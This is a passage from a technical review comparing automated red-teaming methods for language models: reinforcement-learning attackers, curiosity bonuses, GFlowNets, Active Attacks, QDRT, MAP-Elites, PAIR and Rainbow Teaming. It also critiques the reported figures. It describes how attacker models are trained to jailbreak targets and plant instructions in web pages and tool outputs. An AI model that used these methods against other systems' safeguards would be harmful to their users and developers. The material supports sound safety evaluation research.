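Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce the narrowing with other models. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target, called the defender, was Phi-4-mini. Both are open models. For each attacker update, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. A classifier judged the defender's answers, and the attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no bonus for variety. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained to refuse some of the prompts that had worked. Tava did three runs with different random seeds, each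 with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

To measure diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 other requests, turned the prompts into numerical representations of their meaning, and averaged the distances between prompts for the same request. It divided this average by the untrained attacker's to get the share of diversity that remained. Tava measured success as the share of the 26 requests for which the first prompt worked against the untrained defender.

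| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity remaining after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Rise in percentage points | 81 | 58 | 77 |

In runs 1 and 2, diversity rose before it fell. In run 1 it reached 1.41 times its initial value after one update and stayed above the initial value for eight updates. In run 2 it reached 1.66 times its initial value after the second update. In run 3 it began at about its initial value and then declined. The three-prompt example shows a similar pattern. Its probabilities are more even at λ = 0.5 than in the reference model, and become lopsided only when reward has more weight. An attacker that starts out strongly favoring some prompts may likewise spread out before it concentrates. Tava did not test this explanation, and early measurements varied so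 much between runs that some of the rise could be chance.

Tava had decided in advance to count diversity as reduced only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval was below 0.75 and the attacks remained effective. None of the runs met this criterion after 8 or 16 updates, and all three met it after 24. However, Tava decided to stop at update 24 partly because of the budget, and had already seen that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22. Choosing when to stop after seeing favorable results can make them look more certain than they are.

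The prompts also grew longer during training, and longer prompts tend to be closer together on this measure. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the remaining diversity was 0.68 to 0.72. The intervals for these values reached above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so diversity probably fell, though by less than the main figures suggest.

The experiment used a single training setup, so it could not show what caused the fall. Tava had no comparison run that rewarded the attacker for diversity, although *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) makes that kind of comparison for another attacker. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), added a run with a fixed defender and another that halved the attacker's learning rate, but again none that rewarded diversity.

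Against the unchanging defender, diversity fell to 0.50 after 12 updates, compared with 0.89 when the defender also trained. After 24 updates the two runs were almost level, at 0.52 and 0.55, and the run with the lower learning rate was at 0.71. The search can therefore narrow even when the defender does not adapt. There was only one run of each kind, so the differences in timing are less certain.

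The follow-up also shows that one type of prompt can become dominant with only a small advantage. Near the end of the run with a training defender, more than 80 percent of the attacker's prompts began with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62 percent of the time. The attacker had largely abandoned other prompts even though they still succeeded 52 percent of the time, much as the light penalty in the example nearly eliminates B. Tava notes that the common prompts may have improved with practice, so part of the ten-point gap could exist because the attacker used them more often.

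### Restarts and separate runs for each harm

A defender of single-objective search can reply that it need not be limited to one run. Restarting the optimizer from different places may lead it to different failures, and giving each harm on the list its own run ensures that none is skipped.

Restarts help less when one kind of failure attracts most of the runs. Suppose a target has ten kinds of failure and each run finds one. If all ten are equally likely, 20 runs will find almost nine of them on average. If one kind attracts 90 percent of the runs and the other nine share the rest equally, 20 runs will find fewer than three on average. Tava's three runs show some of both patterns. Prompts that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up 79, 63 and 32 percent of the successes at the end of the runs. The mixture of strategies therefore differed between runs, but this strategy was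 the most common in all three.

Separate runs for each harm are more dependable, and PAIR already works this way. Its 100 objectives come from ten categories of harm, so an optimizer that succeeds on most of them has found many types of harm, even if it used the same approach every time. Compiling the list of objectives need not take much work. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write goals in batches of 200, and also turned an existing collection of human red-teaming attempts into goals.

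A list of harms restores variety only in which harms the attacker targets. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker often learned a small set of tactics even when its goals were varied. In Tava's first experiment, the untrained attackers succeeded at least once in eight tries on four to six of the 26 harmful requests. The trained attackers succeeded on all 26, but their prompts for each harm had become more alike.

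A tester who also wants different ways of asking can list those too, and run PAIR once for every combination. For 100 combinations, this would take at most 9,000 queries at Chao and colleagues' settings. Rainbow Teaming needs the same two lists, so this requirement doesn't favor either method. The remaining difference is that each PAIR run starts from scratch, while a quality-diversity search can adapt a fraud prompt that worked into a malware prompt.

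## Can a trained attacker model be kept diverse?

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker's attacks less varied because it rewards only harm. Since 2024, researchers have tried to keep trained attackers diverse by rewarding variety as well, by dropping the goal of maximizing reward, and by changing the target during the search. These methods fall between pure optimization and MAP-Elites, and one of them uses the MAP-Elites grid.

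### A bonus for new prompts

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues introduced in 2024, pays the attacker extra for prompts unlike its earlier ones. In simplified form, the objective becomes

maximize E[R(y) + w × N(y)],

where R(y) is the harmfulness of the target's responses to prompt y, N(y) is the prompt's novelty, and w is the weight of the bonus. Novelty is high when a prompt shares few words with earlier prompts and lies far from them in a numerical representation of meaning. Suppose the attacker has already written a fraud prompt that scores 0.9. Another copy still earns 0.9, but a first malware prompt that scores 0.8 and gets a bonus of 0.2 earns 1.0.

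In practice, the curiosity bonus added little diversity. Beutel and colleagues tested it in December 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo as the target, measuring diversity as the average distance in meaning between prompts. Adding the bonus to plain reinforcement learning raised diversity from 0.02 to 0.08, but the success rate fell from 96 to 69 percent and varied widely between training runs. When they read the prompts, they found them fairly uniform despite the higher score. Kwon and colleagues had each attacker write 1,024 prompts against a small open model, grouped the successful ones by similarity, and counted each group as one unique attack. Plain reinforcement learning produced three unique attacks. Adding the bonus produced four, and the success rate fell from 92 to 37 percent.

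The measure of novelty is the weak point, because an attacker can earn the bonus by rewording an old trick or applying it to a new subject. Either change makes the prompt differ from earlier ones.

### Generated goals and a reward for changing tactics

To score each attack against its own goal, Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a yes-or-no question about the target's response. One harmless example asks whether the response urges daily exercise. The attacker then makes several attempts at the same goal, and its reward for each is a product:

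reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from past attempts × brevity.

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt and keeps the prompt close to an example written for the same goal. The difference term applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the attempt's similarity to the closest earlier one. One version first removes the part of each prompt's numerical representation that encodes the goals, so the attacker earns the difference reward by changing the style of its prompts.

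The brevity term is there because attackers had learned to look diverse by adding arbitrary text. Multiplying the factors prevents the attacker from neglecting one and compensating with the others.

| Attacker | Diversity | Diversity of style | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
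| Generated goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Goals and difference from past attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Goals and difference in style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The new rewards restored much of the lost variety of style but moderately lowered the success rate. An attack counted as successful if a general classifier flagged the response for some kind of harm. When Beutel and colleagues instead checked the responses against the attackers' assigned goals, the success rate was 15 percent with generated goals alone and 3 percent for both versions that also rewarded difference. The attackers were getting the target to break its rules, but mostly not in the ways they had been assigned.

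A likely reason is that the success term averaged two scores, one from the goal's own question and one from the general classifier. A harmful response that missed the goal could still score 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. Beutel and colleagues also trained attackers to plant instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the target reads. No general classifier can judge that task, so the goal's question was the only measure of success, and the trained attackers met their goals 32 to 42 percent of the time. Naming a goal seems to help only if the attacker gets little reward when it misses that goal.

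### Sampling in proportion to reward

An attacker trained as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of maximizing the reward. A prompt that is almost as harmful as the best one therefore comes up almost as often. Lee, Kim and colleagues applied the method to red-teaming in 2024.

In the earlier three-prompt example, the rewards add up to 2.3, so a GFlowNet should generate prompt A, which has a reward of 0.9, 39.1 percent of the time (0.9 / 2.3).

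| Prompt | Reward | Maximizing reward | Proportional to reward | Version used in red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud, role play | 0.9 | 100% | 39.1% | 59.7% |
| B: malware, claimed authority | 0.8 | 0% | 34.8% | 32.9% |
| C: harassment, direct request | 0.6 | 0% | 26.1% | 7.4% |
| Expected reward | | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The last column shows the distribution that *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives for the method of Lee and colleagues. Reward maximization with a KL penalty reaches the same distribution at its optimum. The column uses a penalty weight, β, of 0.1. In this form, a GFlowNet has the same target distribution as penalized reinforcement learning but trains the attacker differently. The GFlowNet loss lets the attacker learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of prompts from earlier in the run, which helps it retain attacks it has stopped writing.

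Even perfect proportional sampling spreads probability over prompts rather than kinds of hazard. If 1,000 wordings of prompt A each score 0.9, and B and C have one wording each, the attacker would write a version of A 99.8 percent of the time. A kind of failure that is easy to reword can therefore crowd out the others even when training works correctly.

### Stable-GFlowNet

Training often does go wrong, however. The usual loss for a GFlowNet is

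L(x) = [log Z + log p(x) − log R(x)]²,

where R(x) is the reward that p(x) should match. The loss is zero for every prompt only if p(x) = R(x) / Z, which makes Z the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Nobody can compute that sum, so the program learns an estimate of log Z while it trains the attacker.

In the three-prompt example, Z is 2.3. If the estimate is 23, the loss pushes every prompt toward one-tenth of its correct probability, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. Each update then lowers the probability of whatever prompts the attacker happened to write, however harmful they were. These effects cancel out over many prompts, but they add noise in a small batch.

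Stable-GFlowNet, which Kwon and colleagues published in May 2026, removes Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

L(x₁, x₂) = [log(p(x₁) / p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]².

With probability proportional to reward, this loss is zero for A and B when A is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times as likely as B, regardless of Z. The program also ignores pairs with similar rewards, because the difference may be due to chance. At the paper's main setting, it compares two prompts only if one reward is at least about 1.65 times the other. It would therefore not compare A and B directly, but it could compare each with a prompt that the target refuses.

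The third change is meant to stop the attacker from writing gibberish, which the harm classifier sometimes scores at 0.2 or 0.3. Without a safeguard, attackers trained with either the old or the new loss learned to write gibberish and found no successful attacks. Earlier work prevented this by multiplying the reward by the prompt's probability under the reference model, but that keeps the attacker close to what the reference model would have written anyway. Kwon and colleagues instead set the reward to zero if the seven least likely tokens in a prompt are too improbable on average, and leave it unchanged otherwise.

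This filter made the largest difference, raising the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67 with the old loss. Comparing pairs raised the number to 108, and ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised it to 121. Replacing log Z with a batch average or median worked about as well as comparing pairs (106 and 110), so the benefit of comparing pairs comes from no longer learning Z. The pairwise form is useful mainly because it lets the program skip noisy comparisons.

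Over three runs of the full comparison, Stable-GFlowNet averaged 134 unique attacks and the ordinary GFlowNet about 18, with success rates of 93 and 94 percent respectively. A run took 2 to 2.5 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The gain was much smaller when Kwon and colleagues counted types of harm. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts fell into seven of the classifier's categories and the ordinary GFlowNet's into four. Violent crime was the most common category for every method. Most of the new variety was therefore within categories the attacker had already found.

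*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same instability in FlowRL, a related method for training models to reason, in which a small network estimates Z. Replacing the network's output with random numbers did not hurt accuracy, which was 36.2 percent, compared with 35.6 percent for the trained network. In a published training log, the gradient exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps. The paper's own method estimates Z from each batch. It reached success rates of 82.5 and 79.5 percent on two red-teaming benchmarks, in a setting where FlowRL failed to converge. These results support the claim about stability, but success rates don't measure how varied the attacks were.

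### Retraining the target

Active Attacks, released in September 2025, keeps the attacker's objective the same and changes the target. Yun and colleagues noticed that attackers trained for diversity still settled on one category of harm. In their examples against a small Qwen model, the attacker with a novelty bonus kept generating prompts about weaknesses in computer networks, and the GFlowNet attacker kept generating prompts about how to find out where someone lives. The prompts in each set still differed enough, on the usual measure of meaning, to count as diverse.

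Their explanation is that an attacker gains little by exploring once it has found an easy source of reward. A new category yields almost no reward until the attacker gets good at it, while another question about home addresses earns reward immediately. Active Attacks removes the easy reward as follows.

1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps and save every prompt whose score passes a threshold.
2. Have the target write a refusal to each saved prompt, and fine-tune it on these pairs.
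3. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty its replay buffer.
4. Repeat against the retrained target, for 5,000 attacker steps in all.
5. Train a final attacker to imitate the prompts saved in every round.

In the three-prompt example, suppose that fine-tuning cuts the reward of each refused prompt to 0.05. With β at 0.1 as before, the attacker's ideal distribution changes like this:

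| Prompt | Original target | After it learns to refuse A | After it learns to refuse A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.7% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| B | 32.9% | 81.6% | 0.2% |
| C | 7.4% | 18.4% | 99.6% |

The attacker's prompts still narrow within each round, but onto something different each time, so the saved prompts from all the rounds together are varied. Resetting the attacker's weights between rounds may be important. Tava's experiment also retrained the target during the search, but the attacker kept its weights between rounds and its diversity still fell. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

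Yun and colleagues report that Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the 11 hazard categories of Llama Guard 2, the classifier that supplied the reward. They give one example prompt for each of the six, which shows that the attacker could reach those categories but not how often it did. It is also doubtful that some of these prompts are hazardous. The example for "specialized advice" is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus.

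The paper also measures how often two prompts fall into different categories, and Active Attacks does well on this measure against all four targets. However, harmless results count as their own category, so an attacker that wrote only privacy prompts and failed half the time would score about 0.5 for diversity. The measure therefore means little unless the success rate is also high.

In the best-known result, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen model to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28 percent of the time and the GFlowNet 0.07 percent. Across four target models, the averages were 28 and 0.2 percent. The paper calls the Qwen result an improvement of more than 400 times, but that ratio compares two attackers on two different targets. A fairer reading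 is that training on Active Attacks prompts protected the model against the GFlowNet's attacks, while training on the GFlowNet's prompts left many weaknesses unfixed.

Active Attacks had an average success rate of 89 percent against the original targets, compared with 97 percent for the ordinary GFlowNet. For the Qwen target, retraining added 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training, an increase of 6 percent. Both methods made the same number of reward queries. At 128 prompts per step, 5,000 steps come to 640,000 prompts, including repeats from the buffer.

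The tester must also be able to fine-tune the target, which rules out many commercial models. If the target learns to refuse prompts beyond those it was trained on, retraining may hide a weakness in the original model before the search finds it.

### Rewarding the attacker for reaching a named cell

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents QDRT, a method that tells the attacker which kinds of hazard to look for and withholds the reward if it finds something else. None of the methods above does both. Wang, Xue and colleagues released QDRT in June 2025 and have since revised the paper. Its grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack.

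At each step the program picks a cell and instructs the attacker to write a prompt for it. The reward is the average, over the target's responses, of

P(response is in the requested category) × P(prompt is in the requested style) × P(response is unsafe).

Suppose the attacker is instructed to elicit a privacy violation through role play. One prompt in the right style draws a hateful response, and the three factors are 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95, so the reward is 0.02. Another prompt draws a milder response that does violate privacy. Its factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so the reward is 0.49. Because the factors are multiplied, the attacker can't get a high reward by ignoring its instructions, as it could when Beutel and colleagues averaged two measures of success.

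QDRT also trains four attackers, each responsible for some of the styles, and every 400 steps it reassigns the styles according to which attacker produces them most. Its replay buffer is a MAP-Elites grid that keeps several prompts per cell and drops the least harmful one when a cell is full. Judges decide which cell each prompt belongs in, whereas Rainbow Teaming assumes that the mutator followed its instructions. QDRT trains the attackers with the GFlowNet method and the new reward.

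In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used PAIR to strengthen a set of existing prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write similar ones. They trained it further with REINFORCE (a basic form of reinforcement learning), an ordinary GFlowNet, or QDRT. Each method had 5,000 steps and the same number of evaluations, and they ran each one five times. The table gives coverage first and then QD-score.

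| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, cells not named | 60%, 52.2 | 69%, 51.9 | 73%, 80.0 |
| Fine-tuned only, cells named | 75%, 64.0 | 83%, 66.3 | 82%, 101.1 |
| REINFORCE | 58%, 64.2 | 58%, 63.9 | 68%, 81.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74%, 80.2 | 75%, 77.0 | 80%, 101.3 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102.2 | 98%, 93.9 | 98%, 130.2 |

The paper reports gains of 25.97 percent in QD-score and 27.63 percent in coverage over earlier methods, including REINFORCE and GFlowNet. The table shows that these are relative gains over GFlowNet alone, averaged over the three targets. The coverage gain over GFlowNet was 21 percentage points. Compared with REINFORCE, QD-score was about 55 percent higher, and coverage was about 60 percent higher, a gain of 36 percentage points.

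QDRT gained nearly all of its QD-score advantage over the GFlowNet by filling more cells. Dividing each QD-score by the number of filled cells gives an average harm score per filled cell of 0.70 for the GFlowNet and 0.69 for QDRT against Llama, 0.67 and 0.62 against Gemma, and 0.82 and 0.86 against Qwen.

QDRT took about 48 hours to train, compared with 112 for each of the other two methods. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to training several attackers in parallel, so it reflects a shorter training time, not fewer queries.

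### The grid, the names or the extra attackers

The evidence is clearest for naming the categories. The first two rows of the table compare attackers that had the same examples and no reinforcement learning, grid buffer or team of specialists. Naming the cells in the instructions raised coverage by 15, 14 and 9 points, enough to match or slightly exceed the fully trained GFlowNet. The GFlowNet still had the higher QD-score, though only barely on Qwen, so naming the cells accounts for more of the variety than of the harm.

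Wang and colleagues also removed parts of QDRT in a smaller experiment on three weaker targets. Several attackers with the ordinary GFlowNet reward did better than one. Adding the grid buffer improved results further, as did naming the cell in the reward, and assigning styles by performance gave the best results. The number of attackers seems to matter little once there are at least two. Against Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 96 percent with two attackers and 98 percent with either four or eight, while the QD-score rose from 91.3 to 99.6.

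Wang and colleagues did not train a single attacker with the cell named in its reward, so it is hard to separate the benefit of using specialists from the benefit of naming the cell. They also scored the GFlowNet baseline on a list of cells that they had not given it, which favors QDRT. When they had another model relabel the attack styles, QDRT's average lead in QD-score was still about 29 percent. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on how one judge labels attacks, but the relabeling used the same 11 styles.

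On this evidence, the grid helps a trained attacker mainly as a list of things to ask for. Storing good prompts in the grid and using extra attackers also help, but a tester could probably get much of the improvement in coverage by putting the same list into the instructions and reward of an ordinary attacker.

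## Which covers more hazards for the same number of queries?

In February 2026, Munshi and colleagues compared five ways of searching for harmful prompts, giving each 15,000 queries. MAP-Elites found more harmful cells than the other methods on the two targets that any method could break. But it did not always fill the most cells, and the test's design favored it. In a smaller 2026 experiment with equal budgets, a grid-based search found a wider range of toxic prompts than an ordinary evolutionary search, but sorting prompts into species brought no reliable gain.

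### Five methods on one grid

Only MAP-Elites used the 625-cell grid of indirectness and claimed authority during its search, and Munshi and colleagues sorted the other methods' prompts into cells afterwards. A cell counts as harmful if its best prompt scores above 0.5. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and the other two targets from 2025. Each table entry gives coverage followed by the number of harmful cells.

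| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.04%, 370 | 36.32%, 146 | 72.32%, 0 |
| PAIR | 61.44%, 291 | 63.20%, 73 | 58.56%, 0 |
| TAP | 41.76%, 255 | 25.60%, 68 | 30.08%, 0 |
| GCG | 7.20%, 173 | 34.72%, 0 | – |
| Random prompts | 5.28%, 30 | 0.80%, 3 | 4.96%, 0 |

On Llama-3-8B, MAP-Elites filled only ten more cells than PAIR but had 79 more harmful ones. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled 168 more cells, yet MAP-Elites had twice as many harmful ones. MAP-Elites led because a larger share of the cells it filled were harmful. On Llama-3-8B the share was about 94 percent, compared with 76 percent for PAIR, and on GPT-OSS-20B it was 64 percent, compared with 18 percent. This is surprising, because I would expect an optimizer to find a few severe failures and a quality-diversity search to find many milder ones.

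When a search explores little, a high share of the cells it fills can still be harmful, but the number of harmful cells will be low. On Llama-3-8B, random prompts filled only 33 cells, and 30 of them (91 percent) were harmful. The higher share on GPT-OSS-20B is therefore not a merit in itself, although Munshi and colleagues treat it as one and call it "vulnerability density".

PAIR's map of GPT-OSS-20B also shows that an apparently safe cell is only weak evidence of safety. PAIR filled 322 cells in which nothing scored above 0.5. MAP-Elites found 146 harmful cells on the same target, and at least 73 of them must have been either empty or apparently safe on PAIR's map.

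The ranking could also be different with another budget. The tables compare the methods only after 15,000 queries. At that point, MAP-Elites was still filling new cells on Llama-3-8B, whereas its coverage on GPT-OSS-20B had leveled off early. A tester with 1,000 queries would have fewer than two per cell, and the experiment doesn't show which method would be ahead by then.

### Errors and gaps in the figures

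The table lists 173 harmful cells for GCG on Llama-3-8B, which is impossible because GCG's coverage of 7.20 percent comes to only 45 cells. The 173 may be a count of harmful prompts. The other baselines' harmful-cell counts could be prompt counts too, even though none of them exceeds the number of filled cells. The MAP-Elites figures are more consistent, since multiplying the number of filled cells by the average fitness gives the QD-score on all three targets. The mistaken remark that GPT-5-Mini had the lowest QD-score is therefore probably a slip in the text.

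A prompt's cell depends on its wording and not on the target's response, so random prompts should fill about the same number of cells on every target. But they filled 33 on Llama-3-8B, 31 on GPT-5-Mini and only five on GPT-OSS-20B. Either the random prompts differed greatly between targets, or a cell counted as filled only if the response reached some minimum score. If there was a minimum score, coverage partly measures harm, and a target that refuses firmly will look unexplored. Munshi and colleagues suggest that large parts of GPT-OSS-20B's map were hard to reach with the changes MAP-Elites made to its prompts. With a minimum score, the search may instead have written prompts for those cells that the target refused.

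The zeros for GPT-5-Mini are also hard to interpret. MAP-Elites, PAIR and TAP all reached a maximum of exactly 0.50 on this target, as did GCG on GPT-OSS-20B. Three different searches are unlikely to stop at the same round number by chance. If the program averages the two judges' scores, a response that one rates 1 and the other 0 gets exactly 0.50 and counts as safe. Munshi and colleagues read the 0.50 maximum as a sign of stronger alignment. If averaging explains it, many of GPT-5-Mini's 452 filled cells may hold responses on which the judges disagreed, and a person would have to read them to tell whether they are harmful. Munshi and colleagues call human validation an important next step.

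Munshi and colleagues also report an odd result from replacing the ten-category harm score with a simple toxicity classifier. Average fitness fell to 78 percent of its earlier value on each of the three targets, and the three ratios agree to within 0.05 percentage points. Separate searches on such different models would hardly ever match so closely. The figures look like estimates calculated from the main results, although the paper presents them as experimental results.

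The tables also give a single number for each method and target, with no range over repeated runs. Another run could easily reverse a ten-cell lead in coverage. Gaps of 79 and 73 harmful cells are less likely to be due to chance, but readers can't tell how much less likely without that range.

### Did the other methods get a fair trial?

All five methods had 15,000 queries, but some could not use them well. According to Munshi and colleagues, every experiment started from 100 varied prompts that covered the categories of harm. If those prompts served as PAIR's objectives, the standard version would have stopped after at most 9,000 queries. To use all 15,000, it must have continued after succeeding, restarted, or used larger settings. The choice affects coverage because restarts tend to produce new approaches, while further work on a successful prompt tends to produce variations of it.

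If each altered prompt counts as a query, 15,000 queries cover about 29 of the 500 steps in a standard GCG run on one harmful request. That would help to explain why GCG never exceeded 0.5 on GPT-OSS-20B, where random prompts reached 0.97. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how gradient methods would perform with their usual number of queries.

MAP-Elites, by contrast, used information about the test that PAIR and TAP lacked. Half of its changes to prompts were designed to move them along one of the grid's two axes. Nothing in PAIR or TAP favored varying either feature unless doing so helped an attack. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, naming the cells in a trained attacker's instructions was enough to raise coverage. A version of PAIR given the same instructions might fill more cells too, so comparing MAP-Elites with PAIR and TAP can't separate the benefit of keeping an archive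 from the benefit of knowing the axes.

However, knowing the axes should mainly help with coverage, and MAP-Elites' clearest lead was in harm. A more likely explanation is that MAP-Elites was not restricted to a particular harm. Because fitness is the highest of the ten harm scores, a cell becomes harmful as soon as one prompt with the right phrasing elicits any of those harms. PAIR has to keep pursuing the objective it was given, even when the target refuses that objective and would readily comply with another. If GPT-OSS-20B resisted most objectives but had one weak category, MAP-Elites could have filled much of the map with prompts that exploit that category.

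MAP-Elites found more combinations of phrasing and claimed authority that led to some harmful response than PAIR did. The count does not show whether it also found more types of harm, because the type of harm isn't one of the grid's dimensions. The results therefore support a narrower claim than Munshi and colleagues make when they call the 370 cells "distinct vulnerability niches".

The way prompts were rated may also have limited the coverage any method could reach. Language models asked to rate something from 0 to 1 tend to give round numbers. If the model that placed prompts on the grid gave only multiples of 0.05, each scale would have 21 possible values for 25 steps, and four rows and four columns would stay empty whatever the search did. That would leave 441 reachable cells, or 71 percent of the grid, which is close to the highest coverage in the experiment, 72 percent.

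The unreachable rows would lie just below authority levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Munshi and colleagues report thin bands of low fitness at about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80 on Llama-3-8B's map, and similar bands for the other targets. They conclude that models change their behavior at particular levels of authority. Some of the bands could instead be rows that the rating model seldom used, where the search had few chances to find anything. This is a conjecture that anyone with the data could test by counting the ratings. If it is right, MAP-Elites and PAIR each filled almost 90 percent of the reachable cells on Llama-3-8B, and their coverage was similar partly because neither had much left to fill.

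### Rainbow Teaming against PAIR

An older comparison used a grid that included the type of harm. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues tested Rainbow Teaming and PAIR on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful behaviors. Rainbow Teaming produced ten prompts for each behavior, using its usual attack styles. They ran PAIR with the same language model that rewrote prompts for Rainbow Teaming, and also quoted a published result for PAIR with Mixtral, another open model, as the attacker. They drew four responses to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful.

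| | PAIR with Mixtral | PAIR with Rainbow Teaming's model | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the final set | – | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Successful prompts, by Llama Guard | – | 14 | 66 |
| Behaviors covered, by Llama Guard | – | 11 | 41 |
| Successful prompts, by JailbreakBench's classifier | – | 1 | 8 |
| Behaviors covered, by JailbreakBench's classifier | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Rainbow Teaming covered more behaviors than PAIR by both classifiers, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the classifier. By Llama Guard, it covered 30 more than PAIR with the same model. By JailbreakBench's stricter classifier, it covered six more, and only three more than PAIR with Mixtral. Llama Guard's results may also be slightly biased toward Rainbow Teaming, because the search used Llama Guard's scores to help choose which cells to try next. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues used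 Llama Guard's score to decide which prompts to keep. The success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search exploited Llama Guard's mistakes.

Rainbow Teaming probably used more queries than PAIR. Its 1,000 prompts were selected by a search that tried up to 64 candidates per iteration in this test. At 64 per iteration, the search would have matched PAIR's 2,000 prompts after about 31 iterations. Samvelyan and colleagues do not say how many iterations this test ran, but their main experiments ran for 2,000, which at the same rate would be up to 128,000 candidates.

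PAIR's count is unclear as well. The team ran 20 conversations for each of 100 behaviors, or 2,000 in total, and took one prompt from each conversation. If every conversation had the usual three attempts, PAIR used up to 6,000 queries. If each had only one, the attacker never got to learn from a refusal, which is PAIR's main feature. The comparison shows that Rainbow Teaming ended with a better set of prompts, but not that it finds more per query.

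After the team fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on Rainbow Teaming prompts, PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14 percent to zero, as measured by Llama Guard. Rainbow Teaming's archive was therefore varied enough to protect the model from attacks that another method had written. However, PAIR rarely succeeded even before the fine-tuning. It would be more informative to run the reverse test, training the model on PAIR's prompts and then attacking it with Rainbow Teaming.

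### When many cells hold the same attack

Putting both harms and styles on the grid does not guarantee that each cell holds a different attack. Rainbow Teaming filters out prompts worded too much like their parents, which removes about 24 percent of candidates. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned this filter off, the success rate of the finished archive rose from 92 to 99 percent, so the search looks better without the filter if it is judged only by the number of harmful cells.

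However, the prompts had become much more alike. Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts in a set share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A file-compression program could shrink the archive's text about twice as much as before because so much of it was repeated. The search had found a few effective prompts and copied them into many cells with small changes. This may still help a developer by revealing one weakness that works everywhere, but it doesn't show 99 separate weaknesses. A count of harmful cells is more convincing when reported with a measure of how different the prompts are.

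Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether reusing the archive helps when both versions of the search are given the categories. Both searched for trivia questions that Llama 2-chat 7B would answer wrongly, using a grid that sorted questions by topic, length and question word. One version rewrote questions from the archive, while the other wrote a new question each time. Reusing the archive raised coverage from 90 to 97 percent and average fitness from 0.79 to 0.91. The questions were also more varied, with self-BLEU falling from 0.60 to 0.50.

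A question in this test scored 1 if it exposed an error and 0.1 if the program kept it only as a possible stepping stone. If the averages cover only filled cells, about 87 percent of all cells in the grid held a question that exposed an error with the archive, and about 69 percent did without it. The version without an archive mostly missed short questions, which the language model apparently seldom wrote unless asked. This test isolates the archive's effect better than the comparison with PAIR does, because both versions had the same categories to aim for, although wrong answers to trivia are not hazards.

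### Does sorting prompts into species help?

The natural comparison for ToxSearch-S, the search that forms its own groups of prompts, is ToxSearch, the method it extends. Both alter prompts in the same ways and use the same judge and the same target, Llama 3.1 8B, but only ToxSearch-S keeps separate species.

In the short 2026 conference paper *Diversifying Toxicity Search*, Shelar and Desell ran each version five times for 50 generations. The highest toxicity score was 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, although the text contradicts the 0.73 at one point by giving a maximum of 1.0. The ten most toxic prompts had a median score of 0.66 with species and about 0.45 without. Most prompts were no more toxic with species than without, since 95 percent scored below about 0.3 in both versions. A figure also shows that the prompts from ToxSearch-S covered more topics.

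The short paper does not state how many evaluations each version made, and fifty generations may involve different numbers of queries. Shelar and Desell fixed this in their longer follow-up, *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search*, by giving each method about 1,000 evaluations and seven runs. They also added the grid-based RainbowPlus to the comparison. To measure variety, they took the 50 most toxic prompts from each run, calculated the average distance in meaning between them, and counted how many tight clusters they formed.

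| Measure | ToxSearch-S and ToxSearch | ToxSearch-S and RainbowPlus | ToxSearch and RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest toxicity | No reliable difference (p = 0.19) | No reliable difference (p = 0.17) | No reliable difference (p = 0.20) |
| Average distance in meaning | No reliable difference (p = 0.13) | RainbowPlus higher (p = 0.002) | RainbowPlus higher (p = 0.002) |
| Number of clusters | No reliable difference (p = 0.14) | ToxSearch-S higher (p = 0.046) | No reliable difference (p = 0.43) |

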